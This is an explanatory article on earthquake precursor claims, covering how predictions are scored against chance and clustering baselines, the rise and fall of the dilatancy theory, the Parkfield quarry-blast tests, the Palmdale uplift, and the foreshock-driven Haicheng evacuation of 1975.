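# Earthquake Precursor Claims and the Parkfield Prediction Experiment

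## What an earthquake prediction must state, and how it is scored

Earthquake prediction is the effort to state in advance when and where an earthquake will strike and how large it will be. Most attempts rely on precursors, which are measurable changes claimed to signal a coming earthquake, such as a rise of radon gas in well water, a shift in the speed of seismic waves through rock, or a run of small shocks. Seismologists have searched for precursors systematically since the 1960s. The best-known experiment began in the 1980s at Parkfield, on the San Andreas fault in central California. The US Geological Survey (USGS) expected a moderate earthquake there by 1993 and installed instruments to record any changes before it. The earthquake came in 2004. *Can you predict earthquakes?*, a USGS public page from September 2025, answers "No" and states that neither the agency nor anyone else has ever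 predicted a major earthquake.

### Faults, magnitudes and sequences

The blocks of crust on either side of an active fault move past each other by millimeters or centimeters a year. Where friction locks the fault, the rock on both sides bends and stores elastic strain. Once the stress exceeds the strength of the fault, a small patch slips, the rupture spreads from it, and the two blocks spring back toward their unbent shape. The stored energy heats and breaks rock and produces seismic waves. The fault then locks, and strain begins to build again. Some stretches of fault also creep, slipping slowly without producing an earthquake.

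This account, the elastic rebound theory, suggests that large earthquakes on a fault recur at regular intervals. If each one slips the fault by 3 meters and the blocks move 3 centimeters a year, the fault needs about a century to reload. Seismologists call that time the recurrence interval, and they call an earthquake that supposedly repeats on the same stretch with about the same size a characteristic earthquake. Real faults are less regular, because a rupture may leave part of the stress in place and earthquakes on neighboring faults add or remove some. The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting's *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2011) is a review by ten geoscientists for the Italian government after the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009. It gives the scatter of recurrence intervals as between 0.1 and 1.0 of their average, where 0.1 is nearly regular and 1.0 is what pure chance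 would produce.

Magnitude measures the size of the rupture. The standard scale, moment magnitude, is based on the area that slipped multiplied by the average slip and the stiffness of the rock. The scale is logarithmic, so an increase of one unit means about 32 times the energy, and an increase of two units means about 1,000 times.

Earthquakes come in clusters. The largest earthquake in a cluster is the mainshock, those before it are foreshocks, and those after it are aftershocks. Seismologists can assign these labels only once the sequence is over. A run of small earthquakes with no clear mainshock is a swarm.

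Small earthquakes vastly outnumber large ones, and they do so in a regular proportion, the Gutenberg-Richter law:

log₁₀ N = a − bM

Here N is the number of earthquakes of magnitude M or more in a given region and period, a reflects how active the region is, and b (the "b-value") sets how fast earthquakes become rarer as magnitude rises. Since b is usually near 1, each one-unit increase in magnitude reduces the number about tenfold. An active fault system therefore produces roughly 10,000 earthquakes of magnitude 2 for every one of magnitude 6, so a search for small shocks before a large one will usually find some.

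### Prediction, forecast and early warning

A prediction states in advance the time, place and magnitude of an earthquake, with limits on each. It amounts to an alarm, which is false if no earthquake of the stated kind follows. An earthquake of that kind without a preceding alarm is a miss. A forecast gives the probability that an earthquake of a given size will occur in a given area and period. One outcome cannot refute a forecast of 10%, so the forecaster has to show over many trials that earthquakes follow about one in ten such forecasts. Forecasters can turn forecasts into predictions by raising an alarm whenever the probability passes some threshold, but the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting advised against this for most purposes because the alarm always carries less information than the probability behind it.

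Early warning is neither a prediction nor a forecast, because the earthquake has already begun. Seismometers near the fault detect the first waves, and computers estimate the earthquake's location and size and send an alert that travels faster than the shaking. The USGS's *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities* gives the warning time as seconds to tens of seconds.

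The limits in a prediction matter because luck can satisfy loose ones. To find out how often it will, a tester needs a null hypothesis, an account of what would happen if the claimed precursor carried no information. The simplest is the Poisson process, in which earthquakes strike at a constant average rate and independently of one another. If the rate is λ per year, the chance of at least one in T years is 1 − e^(−λT). The Pacific Northwest Seismic Network's *Earthquake Prediction* counts about 17 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more a year worldwide. Suppose that one region produces 2% of them, and that b is 1 everywhere. The formula then gives these chances of an accidental hit:

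| Prediction | Chance that luck makes it true |
|---|---|
| Magnitude 7 or more, in the region, within a week | 0.7% |
| Magnitude 6 or more, in the region, within a week | 6% |
| Magnitude 7 or more, anywhere on Earth, within a week | 28% |
| Magnitude 7 or more, in the region, within a year | 29% |
| Magnitude 6 or more, in the region, within 90 days | 57% |

Loosening the magnitude by one unit and extending the time window to three months turns a striking prediction into one that is more likely than not to succeed by chance. Leaving out an element weakens a prediction even more. The Pacific Northwest Seismic Network's *What's the difference between predicting and forecasting earthquakes?* gives the example of predicting an earthquake "tomorrow at 7:45 AM", which is almost certain to come true somewhere.

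A prediction should also state a narrow magnitude range. Small earthquakes are much more common than large ones (the Gutenberg-Richter law), so most hits in a wide range fall at its lower end, and a good record there may have nothing to do with the large earthquakes people care about. *Predicting Predictable* (Kossobokov, 2014) therefore puts the widest sensible range at about one unit, and warns against counting earthquakes just below the target range as support. The prediction must name the magnitude scale too. Seismologists first gave the L'Aquila earthquake a local magnitude of 5.8, based on wave heights at nearby stations, but its moment magnitude was 6.3, so a prediction of "6 or more" would have been right or wrong depending on the catalog.

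### Why chance is not enough of a baseline

The Poisson process suits long-run averages, but over days and weeks it is plainly false, because earthquakes trigger one another. Aftershock rates fall roughly in inverse proportion to the time since the mainshock (Omori's law), so the tenth day brings about a tenth as many as the first. Larger mainshocks have more aftershocks, and aftershocks have aftershocks of their own. The ETAS model (for "epidemic-type aftershock sequence"), which the statistician Yosihiko Ogata developed in the 1980s, puts these regularities into one formula for the expected rate of earthquakes at time t:

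λ(t) = μ + Σ κ(mᵢ) g(t − tᵢ)

- μ is the background rate, the earthquakes that plate motion produces without any trigger.
- The sum Σ runs over every earthquake i that has happened before t, with magnitude mᵢ and time tᵢ.
- κ(mᵢ) = A e^(α(mᵢ − m₀)) is the number of aftershocks that earthquake i should trigger directly. It grows exponentially with magnitude above the smallest magnitude in the catalog, m₀. A sets the overall level and α how much magnitude matters.
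- g(t − tᵢ) = ((p − 1)/c)(1 + (t − tᵢ)/c)^(−p) spreads those aftershocks over time. The exponent p, a little above 1, gives the Omori decay, and c, a short delay, keeps the rate finite at the start.

The model draws each new earthquake's magnitude from the Gutenberg-Richter law, regardless of what triggered it. A small earthquake will therefore sometimes trigger a larger one, so the model produces foreshocks without including any process that prepares for the large earthquake. Triggering also accounts for many of the earthquakes. If each earthquake directly triggers 0.8 others on average, chains of triggering raise the long-run rate to 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 times the background rate.

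Zhuang and Sornette (2026), in *How to quantify earthquake predictability?*, describe ETAS as the de facto null hypothesis of the field. A precursor has to give forecasters information that the list of past earthquakes does not. New methods are still compared with ETAS, as the neural network in *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting* (2026) is, but many others have skipped this comparison. The review *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) names the lack of strong benchmarks as one of the biggest problems with earlier AI work on earthquake forecasting.

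### A good precursor and a rare event

Even an informative precursor can make a poor alarm. Suppose a fault has a 0.1% chance of a large earthquake in any week, or about one in 19 years. An instrument there shows an anomaly in 80% of the weeks before such an earthquake and in only 5% of other weeks. No proposed precursor has performed nearly this well.

In 10,000 weeks, nearly two centuries, the fault produces ten large earthquakes, and the anomaly comes before eight of them. The anomaly also appears in about 500 of the other 9,990 weeks. An earthquake therefore follows about eight of 508 anomalies, which is 1.6%, or roughly one in 63. *Earthquake forecasting* (2013) gives the general formula for this probability, λ(1 − ν)/τ, where λ is now the base rate per week, ν the share of earthquakes missed and τ the share of weeks under alarm. In this example, it is 0.001 × 0.8 / 0.0508, or 0.0158.

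The risk of an earthquake is sixteen times higher after an anomaly, but an official who ordered an evacuation at every anomaly would still be wrong more than 98% of the time. The town would evacuate two or three times a year and wait an average of 24 years for a correct alarm. A more sensitive instrument would hardly help, because even if an anomaly preceded every earthquake, only 2% of alarms would be correct. That share depends mainly on how rarely anomalies appear at other times. For half the alarms to be correct, anomalies could appear in no more than about 0.08% of ordinary weeks, or once in 24 years. Few instruments have run that long, so few records could establish such a low rate.

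### Scoring alarms and forecasts

A high hit rate alone is weak evidence of skill, because a permanent alarm catches every earthquake. Testers therefore use a Molchan diagram, which plots the share of earthquakes missed, n, on the vertical axis against the share of time under alarm, τ, on the horizontal axis. A method that never raises an alarm falls at the top left, and a permanent alarm falls at the bottom right. Random alarms fall on the diagonal between them, where n + τ = 1, since alarms that cover 30% of the time catch about 30% of the earthquakes by chance. Skillful methods fall below the diagonal, toward the lower left corner. The imaginary anomaly is far below it, at τ = 5% and n = 20%. Its probability gain, the share of earthquakes caught divided by the share of time under alarm, is 0.8/0.0508, the same factor of sixteen.

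When alarms cover places as well as times, the score depends on how the horizontal axis measures the area covered. If half of a country's land produces 90% of its earthquakes, a permanent alarm over that half misses 10% of them while covering 50% of the area. The alarm appears to show skill, but it only marks where the faults are. Molchan (2008), in *Space-Time Earthquake Prediction*, proved that random guessing stays on the diagonal only if each place is weighted by its long-run rate of earthquakes. With that weighting, the alarm covers 90% and falls on the diagonal, so it does no better than random guessing.

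A single success is very weak evidence that a prediction method works. *Testing Alarm-Based Earthquake Predictions* (Zechar and Jordan, 2008) uses the binomial distribution to test one set of alarms. If alarms cover a tenth of the weighted space and time, they have a 10% chance of catching a test's only earthquake by luck, but less than a 1% chance of catching at least three out of five.

Forecasts need a different score because they give probabilities. The usual score is the logarithm of the probability the forecast assigned to what happened, summed over the test. Information gain is the difference between this score and a baseline's score. For a single earthquake that follows the imaginary anomaly, the gain is the natural logarithm of 16, about 2.8. Averaged over the full record, including missed earthquakes and false alarms, the gain over a constant 0.1% forecast is about 1.9 per earthquake,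 equivalent to multiplying the probability by a typical factor of nearly 7. The result depends on the baseline. Zhuang and Sornette separate the gain of ETAS over complete randomness, which is large and well established, from whatever a new method adds to ETAS, and only the second is relevant to a claimed precursor.

Luen and Stark (2008), in *Testing earthquake predictions*, showed that a weak baseline can mislead, using a rule that draws on no precursor research. The rule predicts that any earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more will be followed by another at least as large within 21 days and 50 kilometers. They applied it to the 2,013 such earthquakes in a world catalog for 2000–2004 and counted 85 successes, leaving out earthquakes that followed a larger one nearby. Then they kept the alarms fixed and shuffled the dates of the earthquakes 1,000 times. No shuffle gave more than 48 successes.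 By a common standard of the field, the rule had beaten chance, with odds of less than one in 1,000 of doing so by luck, but it had only exploited clustering, which the shuffling destroys. Luen and Stark proposed leaving the real earthquake record unchanged and testing whether a method does better than a simple rule of this sort. They compared this to weather forecasting, where a meteorologist who cannot beat the rule "if it rains today, it will rain tomorrow" has little to offer.

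### Matches found afterwards

Most precursor claims begin retrospectively, when a researcher searches the records after an earthquake and finds something unusual shortly before it. Such a match can easily occur by chance. If each of 20 unrelated instruments shows an anomaly in 5% of weeks, the probability that at least one did so in the week before the earthquake is 64%. If the researcher accepts an anomaly at any time in the previous eight weeks, the probability is above 99.9%. Researchers can also choose the threshold, distance and minimum magnitude, which gives them more ways to find a match, even when they act in good faith.

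The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting found that researchers had often guaranteed a correlation by allowing wide ranges of distance, magnitude and lead time, and had rarely collected enough data from quiet periods to count false alarms. Some had also tuned a method on the same earthquakes they used to demonstrate its success. Retrospective tests can rule out methods that fail on past data, but passing one is weaker evidence because the designers could see that data when they developed the method.

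A prospective test removes that advantage by fixing the rules before the earthquakes it will count. The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international network that began such experiments in California in 2007, sets the region, catalog and scoring in advance. Modelers submit a finished model, preferably as code, for other people to run, and cannot change it afterwards. An intermediate form, the pseudo-prospective test, replays past years in order and gives the model only the data from before each forecast date. *Design and Implementation of a 25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (2025) uses this method, which keeps future data out of the calculation, but the people who chose the model may still know which earthquakes occurred in those years.

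A true prospective test takes a long time. The fault in the example above would produce only about five large earthquakes in a century. Testers can pool many regions, or they can lower the magnitude threshold and gain ten times as many earthquakes for each unit of magnitude. However, a result for magnitude 5 applies to magnitude 7 only if the precursor behaves the same way before both.

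## The search for precursors and the dilatancy theory, 1962–1979

Governments began to pay for prediction research before most of these tests existed. In 1962 Japanese seismologists drew up a plan for a nationwide search for precursors, and a national program followed in 1965. The great Alaska earthquake of 1964 prompted a panel under the geophysicist Frank Press to propose a ten-year program for the United States in 1965. Early American researchers mostly measured whatever might change near a fault. According to the USGS, they had no coherent physical model, so the connection between a supposed precursor and an earthquake was often speculative.

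Japanese researchers put much of their effort into measuring changes in the height of the land. Surveys around the city of Niigata indicated that the ground had begun to rise about ten years before the earthquake there in 1964, and the Japanese planned to resurvey 20,000 kilometers of leveling lines every five years. Sykes, in *Earthquake-Prediction Research Outside the United States* (1976), also describes an early false alarm in 1969, when the Boso Peninsula near Tokyo, which had been sinking since the great earthquake of 1923, appeared to be rising. A national committee put the region under intensified observation, but seismologists later attributed the apparent uplift to noise or survey error.

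Soviet results changed most American minds. After an earthquake in 1949 buried the village of Khait in Tajikistan, Soviet seismologists sent an expedition to the surrounding Garm region and kept it there for more than two decades. They timed seismic P waves, which squeeze and stretch rock along their direction of travel, and S waves, which move it sideways and travel more slowly. The ratio of the two speeds, v_P/v_S, is normally about 1.75. Before moderate earthquakes at Garm, it fell by about 10%, then returned to normal just before the earthquake. The anomaly lasted longer before larger earthquakes. The Soviet scientists presented these findings in Moscow in 1971, and American visitors went home to look for the same change.

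### The dilatancy-diffusion theory

A possible explanation already existed. In the 1960s William Brace's team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had squeezed rock samples until they broke. At roughly half the breaking stress or above, a sample begins to swell, because many tiny cracks open inside it. This swelling is dilatancy. Amos Nur of Stanford used it in 1972 to explain the Garm results. Christopher Scholz, Lynn Sykes and Yash Aggarwal of Columbia University's Lamont-Doherty observatory developed the idea in *The Physical Basis for Earthquake Prediction* (1973). Their account of an earthquake runs as follows:

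1. Stress around a locked fault rises until microcracks open in the rock.
2. The cracks open faster than groundwater can fill them, so the pores are no longer saturated and P waves slow down.
3. The water pressure in the pores falls, which strengthens the fault for a while and delays the earthquake.
4. Water seeps in from the surrounding rock (the "diffusion" in the theory's name), and the P-wave speed recovers.
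5. The pore pressure rises again, the fault weakens, and it fails.

P waves slow more than S waves because water resists squeezing but not shearing. The ratio of the speeds is

v_P/v_S = √(K/G + 4/3)

where K is the rock's stiffness against compression and G its stiffness against shear. When cracks lose their water, K falls much more than G. For the ratio to drop by 10% from 1.75, K/G has to fall by about a third. The delay and the final failure follow from the rule for friction on a fault, which slips when

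τ ≥ μ(σ − p)

Here τ is the shear stress along the fault, μ the coefficient of friction, σ the stress that clamps the two sides together, and p the pore pressure. The lower p is, the more tightly the fault is clamped.

The theory also offered a way to predict magnitude. Water takes a time of about L²/D to diffuse through a zone of length L, where D measures how easily it flows, so a zone twice as long takes four times as long to refill. If the cracked zone is about as large as the coming rupture, a longer anomaly means a larger earthquake. Caltech's *An Earthquake—On Schedule* (1974) gives anomaly durations of 5 days for magnitude 3 and 26 days for magnitude 4, about a fivefold increase per unit. At that rate, the anomaly before a magnitude 8 earthquake would last about 50 years. The National Academies' *Methods of Attempting Prediction* (1976), part of a report by an expert panel, estimates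 40 years or more for that magnitude. Seismologists could therefore test the theory quickly only on small earthquakes.

Much of the dilatancy theory's appeal was that it could explain many scattered reports. Swelling rock would lift and tilt the ground. Fresh cracks would expose more rock to water, which would pick up more radon, the radioactive gas that had increased in a well at Tashkent before an earthquake in 1966. Dry cracks would raise the rock's electrical resistance and incoming water would lower it again, so a change in either direction could count as support. The theory also allowed for changes in the number of small earthquakes. A common cause should produce anomalies in several kinds of measurement before the same earthquake, but the panel acknowledged that this had been seen only infrequently. Soviet scientists had a rival model in which most of the cracks closed again before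 the earthquake, which explained the recovery of the wave speeds equally well without requiring water to flow in.

Scholz and his coauthors stated that precursors "occur before many, and perhaps all earthquakes" and expected prediction to be "deterministic rather than probabilistic" (quoted in Main, Bell and colleagues, 2012, *The dilatancy-diffusion hypothesis and earthquake predictability*).

### Blue Mountain Lake and San Fernando

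Sykes had learned of the Soviet results in Moscow and asked Aggarwal, then a doctoral student, to look for similar changes near Blue Mountain Lake, in the Adirondack mountains of New York State. Aggarwal found them in the records of a 1971 swarm there, and was running seven portable seismographs in the area in the summer of 1973 when the ratio fell again. Time magazine reported in 1975 that Aggarwal telephoned Sykes to predict an earthquake of magnitude 2.5 to 3, and that it came two days later, on August 3. Its magnitude was about 2.6. Aggarwal made the prediction beforehand and gave a narrow magnitude range, but small tremors are frequent around Blue Mountain Lake, so a lucky hit was far more likely than for a damaging earthquake.

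Whitcomb, Garmany and Anderson (1973), in *Earthquake Prediction*, went back through records from before the San Fernando earthquake of February 1971, which had a magnitude of about 6.5 and killed 58 people near Los Angeles. They found that P waves had slowed about three and a half years before the earthquake and recovered a few months before it. The change was mainly in the P waves, as the theory required. Castle, Church and colleagues (1975), in *Vertical crustal movements preceding and accompanying the San Fernando earthquake*, found that the ground near the epicenter had begun to rise at about the same time as the wave-speed anomaly began. But the Caltech researchers had used San Fernando to work out how the length of the anomaly depends on the size of the fault, so the earthquake's good fit to that rule could not count as a test of the rule.

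By 1976 a National Academies panel unanimously agreed that reliable earthquake prediction was achievable. Its report, *Outlook for the Future*, expected that within five years scientists would predict a California earthquake of magnitude 5 or more, and that routine announcements would be possible within ten years with enough money. The Chinese government's evacuation of Haicheng before a large earthquake in February 1975 had raised hopes further. The panel also mentioned "many disappointments", mostly from California, in the search for seismic velocity changes.

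### Timing quarry blasts

Many of the measurements that supported the theory used waves from small earthquakes. Seismologists have to calculate where and when each of these earthquakes began. P waves travel about 6 kilometers a second in the upper crust, so an error of 2 kilometers in the distance changes the calculated travel time by about a third of a second, which is as large as some of the reported anomalies. *Variation of P-wave velocity before the Bear Valley, California, earthquake* (Robinson, Wesson and Ellsworth, 1974) provided the best evidence for the theory from central California. It reported that P waves from small earthquakes began to arrive nearly 0.3 seconds late about two months before a magnitude 5.0 earthquake on the San Andreas fault.

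Quarry blasts avoid this problem because they recur at a known place on the surface. Boore, Lindh and colleagues (1975) used them in *A Search for Travel-Time Changes Associated with the Parkfield, California, Earthquake* to study the earthquake of June 28, 1966. The Gold Hill seismic station happened to have opened eight months earlier, within half a kilometer of where the ground later broke. The researchers timed waves from two quarries about 150 kilometers away. For blasts at the Basalt Hill quarry, they subtracted the arrival time at Priest, a station on nearly the same line but closer to the quarry, from the arrival time at Gold Hill. This removes any error in the blast time and most of the effect of the rock between the quarry and Priest.

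Both stations recorded 21 Basalt Hill blasts between December 1965 and March 1967. Their readings always differed by 7.50 to 7.65 seconds, with no shift before the earthquake. A delay like the one at Bear Valley would have been obvious. Boore and colleagues also timed small earthquakes from the Bear Valley region, and those timings did show a trend, with a scatter of 0.20 seconds either way. They traced nearly all of it to differences in where the earthquakes had started, so natural sources can easily produce a false anomaly.

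The team could have missed a precursor. Earlier reports led them to expect one lasting 140 to 500 days, but Gold Hill had recorded for only about 230 days before the earthquake, so there was a remote chance that the anomaly had ended before recording began. Even a 15% drop in wave speed could have escaped notice if it was confined to a zone only 5 kilometers deep and a few kilometers wide. A shorter account, *Quarry Blast Sources and Earthquake Prediction* (Boore, McEvilly and Lindh, 1975), called it "disconcerting" that one of the largest earthquakes in central California since 1906 had shown no velocity precursor at a station practically on top of it.

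Other blasts also showed no clear change in wave speed before earthquakes. Waves from the Eagle Mountain iron mine crossed the source area of the magnitude 6.4 Borrego Mountain earthquake of 1968, and their speed stayed within 2% of its average from 1962 onward. In June 1973, Caltech began monitoring southern California quarry blasts to detect changes before earthquakes (Kanamori and Fuis, 1976, *Variation of P-wave velocity before and after the Galway Lake earthquake*). When a magnitude 5.2 earthquake struck near Galway Lake two years later, the blast measurements had shown no sign that it was coming.

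Supporters could answer that the theory worked best on thrust faults, where one block rides up over the other, as at San Fernando and Blue Mountain Lake. On faults like the San Andreas, where the blocks slide past each other sideways, the cracked zone might be too small for most ray paths to cross. Toksoz, in *Earthquake-Prediction Research in the United States* (1976), considered this likely. This explanation preserved the theory but removed most of its practical value in California, since a network would need stations and wave sources in exactly the right places. After three years of excitement, researchers still had no count of false alarms or misses, and Toksoz listed as unanswered whether velocity changes occur without earthquakes and whether some earthquakes come without velocity changes.

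### The Palmdale uplift

Uplift was already considered a possible warning sign of earthquakes when Castle, Church and Elliot (1976) published *Aseismic uplift in Southern California*. They reported that about 12,000 square kilometers of land had apparently risen between about 1960 and 1974, by as much as 25 centimeters near the town of Palmdale, north of Los Angeles. Palmdale sits on a stretch of the San Andreas fault that last broke in a great earthquake in 1857. Castle and colleagues called the uplift "unusually large and probably unique". The possibility that it was a precursor prompted an intensive measurement campaign, which Sylvester describes in *Dry Tilt and Nearfield Geodetic Investigations of Crustal Movements, Southern California* (1981).

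The evidence came from leveling. A surveyor places a telescope between two upright rods, reads the difference in height, moves the equipment forward and repeats the process for hundreds of kilometers. Random errors largely cancel, but errors that grow with the height climbed do not. If the markings on a rod are off by one part in 10,000, a climb of 1,000 meters produces an error of 10 centimeters, and a survey with different rods can make land that has not moved appear to have risen. Warm ground causes a second error by heating the air just above it, which bends the line of sight. On a slope, the uphill and downhill readings pass through different layers of air, so the bending does not cancel.

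In 1980 David Jackson, Wook Lee and Chi-Ching Liu of the University of California, Los Angeles, concluded that errors connected with the rods had produced the bulge. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Palmdale bulge'* quotes their finding that the corrected data showed no significant vertical motion except at the time of the San Fernando earthquake. Field experiments then confirmed that refraction in the air had affected the southern California surveys too.

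Castle continued to defend the uplift. A 1978 survey found that about two thirds of it had gone, which Castle took as a real collapse, though critics could read the survey as a more accurate measurement of land that had never risen. Castle told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that nobody had recognized the bulge until it had almost disappeared, which made it very hard to confirm or refute. A later defense, *The evolution of the southern California uplift, 1955 through 1976*, treated the uplift as one episode in a cycle of about 50 years and described its relation to the region's earthquakes as poorly defined. That weakens the case for the uplift as a precursor even if the ground did rise, and no great earthquake followed on that stretch of the fault.

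### Whitcomb's forecasts

James Whitcomb of Caltech was one of the few researchers who used the theory to predict larger earthquakes. Among more than a dozen southern California stations, only the one at Riverside had shown a change in wave speed. The speed dropped in early 1972 and was returning to normal by November 1973. Whitcomb used this anomaly, which had lasted at least 13 months, to predict an earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more within about three months. On January 30, 1974, an earthquake of magnitude 4.1 struck nearby.

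*Time* counted this as a success. But if b is near 1, earthquakes of magnitude 4.1 are about 25 times as common as those of magnitude 5.5. By Caltech's scaling, a magnitude 4.1 earthquake should also have followed an anomaly lasting about a month. The earthquake fell inside the time window but did not fit the rule behind the prediction. Caltech suggested that the scaling might not apply because the earthquake was not on a thrust fault.

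Whitcomb next applied the theory near San Fernando, where it had seemed to work best. Seismic waves near the aftershock zone of the 1971 earthquake had slowed again, and in 1976 Whitcomb announced that an earthquake of magnitude 5.5 to 6.5 should occur in the adjoining area within twelve months. Whitcomb called this "a test of a hypothesis" rather than a prediction. LibreTexts' *Earthquake Forecasting by Scientists*, by the geologist Robert Yeats, reports that *People* magazine ran a profile, other seismologists disputed the data, and a Los Angeles city councilman threatened to sue Whitcomb and Caltech. Whitcomb withdrew the forecast, and no such earthquake occurred within the twelve months.

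The forecast was a better test than the lawsuit threat suggests, because it gave an area, a period and a magnitude range. The National Academies panel counted about five earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more in southern California every 20 years. With a b-value of 1, that implies about 0.7 earthquakes a year between magnitudes 5.5 and 6.5. If the forecast area produced a tenth of these, the forecast had only about a 7% chance of coming true by luck, so a success would have been meaningful. The failure damaged a theory whose supporters had promised deterministic prediction.

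### Whether researchers gave up too early

Congress created the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program in 1977, with prediction as one of its goals, but by then interest in the dilatancy theory was fading. Scholz (1997), in *What Ever Happened to Earthquake Prediction?*, argues that seismologists dropped the theory on thin evidence. In Scholz's account, researchers carried out the Californian tests "rather desultorily", on earthquakes of around magnitude 5. The results were inconclusive, yet seismologists treated them as final evidence against both the theory and the velocity precursor, and nobody seriously investigated either again. Scholz blames a long-standing suspicion of earthquake prediction. Charles Richter, who developed the magnitude scale, liked to say that only "fools and charlatans" tried to predict earthquakes, and unusually harsh peer criticism gradually drove researchers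 away. Scholz remained certain that many earthquakes have real precursors.

When John Filson headed the USGS's earthquake studies office, scientists would call him at dinnertime to say they had seen a large signal and wanted something done, he told Johnson (2012) in *Earthquake prediction*. When no earthquake came and Filson called back a few days later, the cause often turned out to be an electronic fault such as a burnt-out capacitor.

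Scholz has a point about the tests, since Boore and colleagues said their result did not rule out an anomaly, and few earthquakes had a station in the right place. But the evidence for the theory was even weaker. Main and colleagues reexamined a graph from the 1973 paper showing the number of small earthquakes falling and recovering before a magnitude 3 earthquake. They simulated a purely random process with a similar average rate and found similar dips. The 1973 paper's rule for magnitude relied on published anomalies of this kind, many of them picked out after the earthquake.

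Main and colleagues also cite evidence that Scholz did not have in 1997. Satellite measurements from the two years before the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009 limit any swelling zone to less than 100 cubic kilometers, or under 5 kilometers across. The rupture was 10 to 20 kilometers long, so the size of such a zone could not have revealed the size of the earthquake. They think the theory's proponents were misled by laboratory results. Brace's samples were intact rock, whereas most earthquakes occur on existing faults, which may slip at stresses too low to open many new cracks. Laboratory presses also deform rock at least ten thousand times faster than the crust deforms, and rock swells less in experiments at slower rates.

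## Haicheng and Tangshan, 1975–1976

While American seismologists were testing a theory, Chinese seismologists collected every observation that might help with prediction and left the explanation for later. Their program began after an earthquake struck Xingtai, south of Beijing, in 1966 and Mao Zedong declared that the country must learn to predict earthquakes. Much of the population lived in simple houses that could not withstand strong shaking, so getting people outdoors in time seemed the most practical way to save them.

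Adams (1976), in *The Haicheng, China, Earthquake of 4 February, 1975*, describes the program in the northeast coastal province of Liaoning. About 250 people there worked full time on earthquakes, and some 10,000 part-time observers watched wells, animals and about 700 simple meters that measured electric currents in the ground. Adams, a New Zealand seismologist, visited in September 1975 and relied mostly on accounts from Chinese scientists and officials, who were proud of their success. Documents about the prediction stayed secret for nearly three decades. *A genuine quake prediction, or inspired guesswork?* (2006), a post on the geology blog Highly Allochthonous, reports that Kelin Wang of the Geological Survey of Canada and colleagues then gained access to them and to key people involved.

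### From a regional concern to a local warning

Around 1970 the State Seismological Bureau identified Liaoning as an area of higher risk, mainly because large earthquakes in 1966, 1967 and 1969 seemed to be getting closer to it. Surveys then showed that the land around the port of Yingkou was sinking 3 to 5 millimeters a year, and from 1973 the ground there tilted faster.

At a meeting in June 1974 the bureau made a medium-term prediction, which Adams learned was for an earthquake of about magnitude 6 in southern Liaoning in 1974 or 1975. The document sent to the State Council, China's cabinet, was vaguer. *The success of the prediction of Haicheng earthquake* (Peng, 2008) quotes it as expecting magnitude 5 to 6 in a region that included Beijing, Tianjin and the northern Bohai Sea. The document also said that most seismologists expected a magnitude 7 somewhere in North China. The evidence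 ranged from a leveling line near Dalian, which had shifted 2.5 millimeters in less than a year, to a long drought followed by a warm winter and a cold spring. Peng worked in Dalian's earthquake office at the time and still believes in prediction.

That winter the warnings became more frequent. On December 20 local governments received a warning of an earthquake of up to magnitude 5, and one of magnitude 4.8 struck near Liaoyang two days later. The tilt continued, so the scientists decided that the main earthquake was still to come. At about this time an alarm led people in the Yingkou area to leave their houses for two days, and nothing happened. On January 28 county authorities were warned that a large earthquake was imminent, but the warning covered places as far apart as Dalian and Dandong, near the North Korean border, and nobody knew where the earthquake would strike.

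The first convincing evidence came on February 1, when a seismograph station in the hills east of Yingkou recorded a tiny shock of magnitude 0.4. The S waves arrived 2.5 seconds after the P waves. Each second of delay corresponds to about 8 kilometers, so the shock was about 20 kilometers away. The station had apparently never recorded one so close. More shocks followed on February 3 with almost the same delay, so they came from about the same distance. Their number rose sharply at 6:30 that evening. The largest, of magnitude 4.7, struck at 7:51 the next morning, and the shocks then became somewhat less frequent.

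The provincial government telephoned an order to the whole province at 10:30 a.m., according to Peng. At 2 p.m. officials met in Haicheng to give the government's instructions to the Haicheng and Yingkou county committees and to army leaders. They decided to shut down some hazardous chemical plants, guard the reservoirs and move people out of dangerous buildings. According to Adams, the 2 p.m. announcement warned the two counties to expect an earthquake within two days. The magnitude 7.3 mainshock struck at 7:36 p.m.

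Adams reports that the afternoon warning gave a place and a time limit but no magnitude. Kelly (2023), in *This Day in History*, recounts that Wang and colleagues concluded there had been no official short-term prediction. They found two official medium-term predictions, and judged that the actions of provincial scientists and officials on the last day amounted to an imminent prediction in practice. In their account, a county government ordered an evacuation, but coverage was extremely uneven, and much smaller communities made many of the critical decisions. The common picture of a single order emptying a city of 90,000 people is therefore misleading.

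### How many lives the evacuation saved

Chinese authorities credited the evacuation with keeping deaths under 300, but the later figure is 2,041. *Historic Earthquakes*, a USGS page, gives an estimate of more than 150,000 deaths and injuries without the prediction and evacuation. Subtracting 2,041 from that estimate would overstate the number of lives saved, because most earthquake casualties are injuries. The page also credits the local style of housing.

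The best measure of the evacuation's effect would compare death rates in places that shook equally hard, some evacuated and some not. Anshan, an industrial city of about a million just north of the evacuation area, is a poor comparison because it shook less and would have had far fewer deaths with or without an evacuation. The shaking there reached intensity VII on China's 12-point scale, against VIII in the town of Haicheng and IX near the epicenter, where virtually every house fell. The evacuation very probably saved thousands of people, since many were outdoors when their houses collapsed, but the estimates above 100,000 are much less certain.

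### Foreshocks and the other anomalies

Wang and colleagues found that the foreshocks alone triggered the final decisions to warn and evacuate. Adams had similarly concluded in 1975 that past earthquakes guided the long-term prediction, ground deformation the medium-term one, and foreshocks the final one.

The reports about wells and animals were of little use for locating an earthquake. They came from all over the province, and the scientists read them as falling along two lines that crossed near Yingkou. Chance alone would have produced many reports: if each of 10,000 people had a one-in-a-thousand chance of noticing something odd on a given day, the province would have received ten a day. People in China often mentioned animals to Adams, who could learn of no controlled experiments. Peng adds that few anomalies appeared near Haicheng up to the eve of the earthquake, and calls this "a very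 dangerous signal". If many anomalies and few anomalies both count as signs of an earthquake, the observations cannot be evidence against one.

Still, the earlier concern led the province to add seismographs, train observers and prepare villages, and officials who had expected a large earthquake for months were more likely to act on a burst of small ones. The medium-term prediction may have made the evacuation possible even if it was partly lucky.

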